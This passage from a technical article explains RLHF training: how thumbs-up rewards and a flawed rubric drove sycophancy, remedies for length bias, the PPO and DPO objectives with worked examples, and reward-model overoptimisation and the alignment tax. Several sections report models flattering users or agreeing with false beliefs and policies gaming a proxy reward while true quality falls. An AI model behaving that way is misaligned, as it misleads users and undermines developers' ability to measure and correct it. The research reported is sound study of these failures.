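OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch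 checks and released the update.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed remains uncertain. The explanation is plausible, though, because a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may be rating an answer that flatters them, whereas Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers judged answers to somebody else's mistaken belief.

### Remedies and how well they work

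Most of the work on remedies concerns length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several approaches. Developers can balance the training pairs so that long answers don't win more often than short ones, or subtract points for length. In ODIN, the reward model learns separate scores for quality and length, and the developer discards the length score before training the policy. Another method adds artificial pairs to teach the reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes of style. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the models often make the same mistakes.

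These methods help, but some of the bias tends to remain. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several length-corrected reward models and reports that even the best one's scores had a correlation of 0.468 with length, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

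Results for the trained policy can look much better. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rewards rescaled to discourage padding, the average was only 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

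However, removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and did worse on open-ended trivia questions. Neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. The model probably learned to sound more confident because confident wording also raised its score, and longer answers no longer did.

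Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such remedies and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than just moved. They recommend training a policy with the corrected reward, then measuring its length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. Checking only length and overall quality, as was done for Qwen3-8B, could miss such a shift.

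Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler way to reduce sycophancy. They placed a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, and had the same reward model score the answers again. This time, the highest-scoring answers were less sycophantic. The model could evidently already distinguish some truthful answers from flattering ones, but its usual scores didn't reflect this enough. A perfect judge of truth would still have done much better.

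After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to holding back a model over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. These changes should catch more of the failures before release, but they don't correct the reward.

### AI judges, principles and rubrics

Developers now also use models as judges, which are cheaper and faster than people. The reward model for Claude 2, released in 2023, learned from people's judgments of helpfulness and an AI model's judgments of harmlessness. Anthropic had introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles.

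By 2025, OpenAI was combining many reward signals, including correctness, safety, user approval, and adherence to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Developers can sometimes do without a ranking from people or an AI judge. The Olmo team, for example, made preference pairs by marking a strong model's answer as preferred over a poorer one.

A rubric is a set of written criteria that a judging model uses to score an answer. The judge's score can serve directly as the reward, so training needs no rankings or separate reward model. A developer can read and edit a rubric, which is hard to do with preferences stored in a network's weights. But a badly worded criterion affects every score.

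Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this risk. They picked 20 values that sound good but seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also prepared an opposite rubric for each value, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of the 40 rubrics.

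After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, and those trained for the opposites did so in 36.9%. A neutral judge gave 37.9%. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, with the largest gap, 6 points, for supportiveness. The average gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might widen it further. (A later section covers what happens when developers push a flawed score hard.)

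These effects are modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce them. When they picked 20 values at random instead, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment used only one small model. It shows that training with a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

It also doesn't settle whether AI judges are more or less prone to sycophancy than people. The figures for human data show which answers people chose, while the figures for rubrics measure how a model behaved after training, so the two can't be compared directly.

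## Training the model against the reward

In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the language model answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People did not write or rank answers during this step.

### The objective

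The training adjusts the policy to raise this quantity, which Ouyang and colleagues call the combined objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\rho$ is its starting point, GPT-3 after being trained for two passes through the demonstrations. The first average is over customers' prompts $x$ and the policy's own answers $y$.

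The reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Demonstrations scored zero on average, so a positive score puts an answer above a typical demonstration.

The next term is the KL penalty. Its log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards unusual text that the reward model may score wrongly. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a divergence of 50 nats cancels one point of reward.

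The last term continues ordinary next-token training on text $z$ from GPT-3's original training data, with $\gamma$ set to 27.8. That number doesn't mean that the term dominated, since rewards and log-probabilities are on different scales. OpenAI called the version with this term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to it. Plain PPO sets $\gamma$ to zero. (The next section covers the losses that this term was meant to prevent.)

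Suppose a customer asks for a short story and the policy writes one of 100 tokens. The reward model gives it 1.5. The policy was $e^{20}$ times as likely to write this exact story as the starting model, so the log-ratio is 20 and the penalty is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4. The net reward is 1.1. That factor is about 485 million for the whole story, which means each of the 100 tokens was about 1.22 times as likely on average. A story that scored 1.3 with a log-ratio of only 5 would have done slightly better, with a net reward of 1.2.

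### Advantage and the value function

Reinforcement learning works by trial. The policy writes answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that did better than expected. The program can't trace the score back through the network to find better weights, as it does in next-token training, because the policy picks discrete tokens and the score can't be differentiated through those picks.

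A net reward of 1.1 might be excellent for a hard prompt but poor for an easy one, so PPO compares the reward with an expectation. The expectation comes from the value function, a separate network that uses the prompt and the answer so far to predict the net reward still to come. If it predicted 0.8 for the story and the story earned 1.1, the advantage is the difference, 0.3.

PPO treats each token as an action and estimates an advantage for each one. If the value function's prediction jumps when the policy introduces a clever twist, the tokens of the twist can get more of the credit than those before it. The basic update then follows this gradient, where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$:

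$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Training against the reward resembles supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own answers, except that every token has a weight. The update makes a token more likely in that context if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### Clipping

Writing answers is slow, so it is wasteful to use each batch for only one update. But after one update the policy has changed, and further updates on the old answers can push it too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited this by tracking how much each token's probability had changed since the policy wrote it:

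$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(u_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

InstructGPT used an $\epsilon$ of 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the policy generated it and has an advantage of 0.3. Raising the probability to 12% lifts this token's term in the objective from 0.30 to 0.36. At 15% the term would be 0.45 without clipping, but clipping holds it at 0.36, so raising the probability past 12% brings no further gain. If the token's advantage were negative, lowering its probability below 8% would bring no further gain.

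The minimum in the formula handles updates that went the wrong way. If the probability of a token with an advantage of −0.3 has risen to 15%, the clipped term is −0.36 and the unclipped term is −0.45. PPO takes the lower value, the unclipped one, so the full gradient still pushes the token's probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping, at best 0.74 with a KL penalty instead, and −0.39 with neither.

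Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, but hundreds of small clipped steps could still take it far from where it started. InstructGPT's KL penalty discourages this by penalizing distance from the starting model.

### The run

The appendix to Ouyang and colleagues gives enough settings to reconstruct the training run:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
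| Episodes | 256,000 |
| Episodes per batch | 512 |
| Batches | 500 |
| Updates per batch | 8, each on 64 answers |
| Updates in total | 4,000 |
| Distinct prompts | About 31,000 |
| Answers per prompt | About 8 on average |
| Pretraining examples mixed in | About 2 million, or 8 per episode |

OpenAI sampled each token from the policy's unadjusted probabilities and allowed answers of up to about 1,000 tokens. For each group of 64 answers, the program added the PPO gradient to 27.8 times the pretraining gradient. OpenAI also kept a running average of the weights, which smooths out the noise of individual updates.

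This took four networks: the policy, a fixed copy of its starting point for computing the penalty, the reward model and the value function.

Each answer contributed to only one PPO update. For the first 64 answers in a batch, the policy was still the one that had generated them, so every ratio was 1. For the last 64, it had changed by only seven updates, so clipping probably had little effect in this run.

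### What the penalised objective aims at

If we leave out the pretraining term, we can work out exactly which policy would maximise the objective. For one prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this distribution:

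$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the objective. The terms in $\rho$ cancel, which leaves:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the same proof for agents that act over many steps.)

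Take a prompt with only three possible answers, and set $\beta$ to 0.5:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.05 | 2 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 88.3% |
| Middling | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 11.3% |
| Bad | 0.60 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.4% |

The probability of the good answer rises from 5% to about 88%, and that of the bad answer falls almost to zero. The average reward rises from −1.10 to 1.76, with a KL divergence of about 2.4 nats. The penalty is half the divergence, so the reward minus the penalty is 0.56. A policy that always gave the good answer would get a reward of 2, but its divergence would be 3.0 nats, leaving only 0.50 after the penalty. The optimal policy therefore still gives the middling answer some of the time.

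### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the belief before seeing the evidence. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior, the belief after taking the evidence into account. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence.

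The KL penalty guards against a faulty reward model, and it also keeps the model's answers varied. Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the single highest-scoring answer to a prompt, even if the reward model were perfect. Someone who asked for a story twice would get the same one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

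This reading also separates choosing a target from reaching it, and training is only one way to reach it. In the toy case, we could leave the weights alone, sample from the starting model, and keep every good answer, 1.8% of the middling ones and about one in 3,000 of the bad ones. The kept answers would have exactly the proportions in the last column of the table. This method would take about 18 samples for each answer kept, whereas the trained policy needs one.

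The formula leaves open whether feedback selects or teaches. It only changes the proportions of answers that the starting model could already write, which resembles selection. But a language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so a large enough reweighting could bring up answers that the starting model would practically never write. InstructGPT's $\beta$ was 0.02, 25 times smaller than in the toy case. At that value, an advantage of 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 150, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

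The run itself was much more limited, because the policy could learn only from answers it produced. With about eight attempts per prompt, an answer the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of appearing, though learning from one prompt can make similar answers more likely on others. After 4,000 updates, the policy was probably still far from the optimum. Much of the restraint on the policy therefore came from stopping training at that point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence.

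Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

### Doing without the value function

PPO is awkward to run because it needs a value function as well as a reward model and has many settings to tune. Several later methods estimate the expected reward more simply.

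Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. Researchers developed it for policies that start from random weights, where a few unlucky samples can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic. In the paper's PPO experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Training also went best when the advantage estimates relied on the answer's final reward instead of the value function's predictions along the way.

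"Back to Basics" recommends REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward so far in training. In a variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others.

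Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1. RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, −1.33 and 0, and GRPO gives 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the RLOO advantages would also shrink to a tenth, but the GRPO advantages would not change. GRPO therefore updates the model just as strongly when the rewards hardly differ, which could amplify noise in a learned reward model.

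DeepSeekMath used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, gives long answers more weight. GRPO averages over answers, so a 100-token answer and a 900-token answer have equal weight in the update. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that DAPO averages over tokens, which gives the longer answer 90% of the weight. DAPO also skips any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, since such a group offers no contrast to learn from.

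### Doing without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the equation above that expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy. That equation contains $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But the loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

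$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The quantity $s_\theta(y)$, a log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, replaces the reward model's score. In the toy case, the final policy's values of this quantity for the good and middling answers differ by 0.5 ln(0.883/0.05) − 0.5 ln(0.113/0.35) = 2.0, which equals the gap between their rewards.

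Training begins with the policy equal to $\rho$, so both log-ratios are zero. Each update then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one and, as in reward-model training, gives the most weight to pairs that are still in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO needs only the policy, a copy of its starting point, and a fixed set of preference pairs. The policy doesn't generate answers during training, so nothing checks what it would now write. Suppose the toy data compare only the good answer with the middling one. A policy that gives the good, middling and bad answers probabilities of 8.9%, 1.1% and 90% has the same DPO loss as the ideal policy, because the ratio between the first two is the same. In reinforcement learning, that policy would write the bad answer nine times in ten, and the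 answer would be scored each time.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a similar three-answer example to prove that DPO's loss has solutions PPO would never reach. They also found signs of the problem in practice when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on safety preferences, starting from a version trained on quite different data. Its answers were safe 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Additional fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference data raised the DPO figure to 71.8%. An iterative version of DPO, which repeatedly collects new pairs from the current policy and labels them with a reward model, reached 99.9%, but its answers were less helpful than PPO's.

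### Which algorithm works best

Comparisons between these methods are only informative if they use the same starting model and the same preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) was an early test of this kind. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 examples, collected preferences on another 10,000 instructions, and compared the resulting answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. People preferred the fine-tuned LLaMA's answers 44.3% of the time before PPO and 55.1% after it. Sampling 1,024 answers from the fine-tuned model and taking the one with the highest reward gave 50.7%, more than half of PPO's improvement, without changing the weights.

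The researchers tested DPO only in a simulation. Language models imitated human judges, and the researchers added random errors to the preferences used for training. PPO and DPO both scored 46.8%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made a broader comparison on Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets and evaluated the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

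The head-to-head results for PPO and DPO vary a lot:

| Comparison | Measure | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Wins against human-written Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 61% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | Wins against Davinci003, simulated judges | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Benchmark average, best of five datasets | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Direct comparison on dialogue, judged by GPT-4 (28% ties) | 42% | 30% |
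| Ahmadian and colleagues | Wins against the dataset's dialogue answers, Llama model, simulated judges | 32.0% | 61.9% |

The last two rows look contradictory, since both come from 7-billion-parameter Llama models and Anthropic's dialogue data. The most likely explanation is that the PPO runs differed in quality. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment, the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO and 60.6 for RLOO, so something had probably gone wrong with it. This also weakens their case for RLOO, which won 64.1% of the time on the same test. RLOO's lead over PPO on Reddit summaries, 77.9% to 67.6%, is probably a fairer comparison, though RLOO learned from four answers per prompt.

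Xu and colleagues show how much the details matter. They trained a 34-billion-parameter code model with PPO, using test cases as the reward. On introductory programming problems, the fine-tuned model they started from solved 38.6% within five attempts. A basic version of PPO with batches of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. These changes to PPO made a much bigger difference than most of the gaps between PPO and DPO in the table. (InstructGPT's batches of 512 were on the safer side.)

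Code was also DPO's weakest area. On a set of competition problems, PPO raised the share solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Even with iterative DPO, the share fell to 3.2%. The test cases gave nearly perfect feedback, so poor preference labels can't explain the result.

For ordinary chat, the choice of data seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 different preference datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Models generated the best data, which had separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The datasets changed scores for instruction-following and truthfulness by several points, but changed scores for factual knowledge by no more than about one. We'd expect this if preference training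 mostly changes how a model uses what it knows.

### What developers use now

Open recipes now often use several of these methods in sequence. *WildTrace* (October 2026) says the typical recipe combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and that GRPO is widely used for the reinforcement learning step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model's own answers as predominant at the frontier, including for reasoning models and agents. The leading commercial labs publish few details of their algorithms, so most evidence about particular recipes comes from open models.

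DPO remains popular partly because it takes little compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used Olmo 3's DPO settings but cut the maximum length to 2,048 tokens, and each run took five hours on six GPUs. Reinforcement learning can be brief too. Arcee, an American developer, spent most of its computing time for Trinity Large on pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, it ran only a short stage of reinforcement learning and released the result as a preview, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

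Training on maths and code has moved furthest from InstructGPT's objective. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used DAPO with a reward for correct answers only, and omitted the KL penalty to encourage exploration. This is in tension with Korbak and colleagues' view that the penalty makes the method work. But a maths problem usually has one right answer, so a policy loses little by settling on it, and a check against that answer is harder to exploit than a network trained on people's preferences.

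## How far to push the training, and what is lost

A policy can go on earning higher rewards after its answers have stopped improving. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but more training made them worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually higher rewards went with lower human ratings.

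One policy had moved about 250 nats. When it summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, it wrote that he "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest". Its summaries had similar misspellings and triple question marks, and often ended with the same plea for help, though a reader could still tell roughly what each post was about. This is overoptimisation, which means training so hard against the reward model that the scores it gives rise while true quality falls.

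### A gold model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score its answers.

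The average gold score rose at first and then fell. One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. So results for single questions are noisy, and the gold model is only a rough substitute for a person.

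### Best-of-n sampling

In the riddle example, Gao and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. This leaves the weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers that a user receives by an amount we can calculate.

Rank all the policy's possible answers by reward, and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. If no answers tie, the KL divergence is:

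$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last column below assumes that rewards follow a bell curve:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 |

In every row, the gain is about 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence. Picking the best of several samples from a bell curve therefore produces roughly the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues reported from Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments.

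### The fitted curves

Because of this pattern, Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. These formulas fitted the gold scores for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty.) With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. At 25 nats the gain is back to zero. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would be twice as high and four times as far away in nats.

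The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and then confirmed that it still held for samples of up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it took longer to overoptimise. Updates can change a policy in many ways that don't affect the reward, so a KL divergence of 10 nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in PPO as in best-of-n. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

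Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has a true quality 1 point above the mean, on average. Selection improves quality by only half the gain in score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must be more systematic, and Gao and colleagues mostly blame answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

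### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allow more optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ stayed about the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

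The gold scores of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. The larger policy gained less because it was better to begin with. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

A recent study has measured the effect of data more precisely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain follows this rule, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed:

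$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Moving further from the start helps only until the distance $K$ reaches roughly $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore extend the useful distance by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, whether the developer began with a thousand or a million. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for plain $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, so PPO would probably have to move further from the start for the same gain.

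Overoptimisation can still occur in DPO, which has no separate reward model, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the data, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Larger models may be less prone to it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods without a separate reward model.

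A learned reward therefore supports only a limited amount of optimisation, which is one reason RLHF runs were short. Ouyang and colleagues tried training a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT for longer than 256,000 episodes, but it didn't help. Developers can optimise further by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the gold score, but they didn't test this.

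A KL penalty doesn't seem to raise the limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it made the policy settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. But Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers' ratings were best with a penalty of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with 0 or 2. These results are compatible, because in a run of fixed length a policy with no penalty moves further from its starting point and may pass its peak.

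### The alignment tax

Training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. This loss is called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found it on several public tests, including SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some with no answer in it), DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models:

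| Test | Examples in prompt? | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
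| | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer. Plain PPO did worse than GPT-3 in every row, by up to 21 points. PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into the training, recovered most of the drop when the prompt contained examples, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Translation stayed 3 to 5 points below GPT-3.

The largest remaining loss was on DROP without examples in the prompt, where PPO-ptx scored 12 points below GPT-3. With examples, the gap was only 2 points, so the model had probably kept most of its ability to answer these questions. Some of the loss may come from the format of its answers, since examples show the model that a few words are enough. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes a full sentence around it, the extra words can more than halve its score.

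The training also didn't lower scores on every benchmark. On RTE, a small test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, GPT-3 scored 61.4% with examples and PPO-ptx scored 76.5%.

### Why pretraining text worked better than a larger penalty

Because the KL penalty already holds the policy near its starting point, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether simply increasing it would protect old abilities. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured divergence from the original GPT-3. Even a penalty of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, didn't restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it sharply reduced the reward. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more restored the scores and reduced the reward much less.

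This is probably because the two terms act on different text. The KL penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts. Those prompts were mostly requests in English for things like stories and ideas, so the penalty did little to directly protect French translation or reading comprehension. It also opposed the reward on the prompts where OpenAI wanted the model to change. The pretraining updates covered a much wider range of text and left the policy freer to change its answers to customers.

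This repair doubled the training time when it used eight pretraining examples per episode. With four, the model's loss on pretraining text often still rose during the run. Early results with 32 looked better, but training took several times as long. The repair also became less effective as training went on. When the researchers doubled the run to 512,000 episodes, scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

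### Less varied answers

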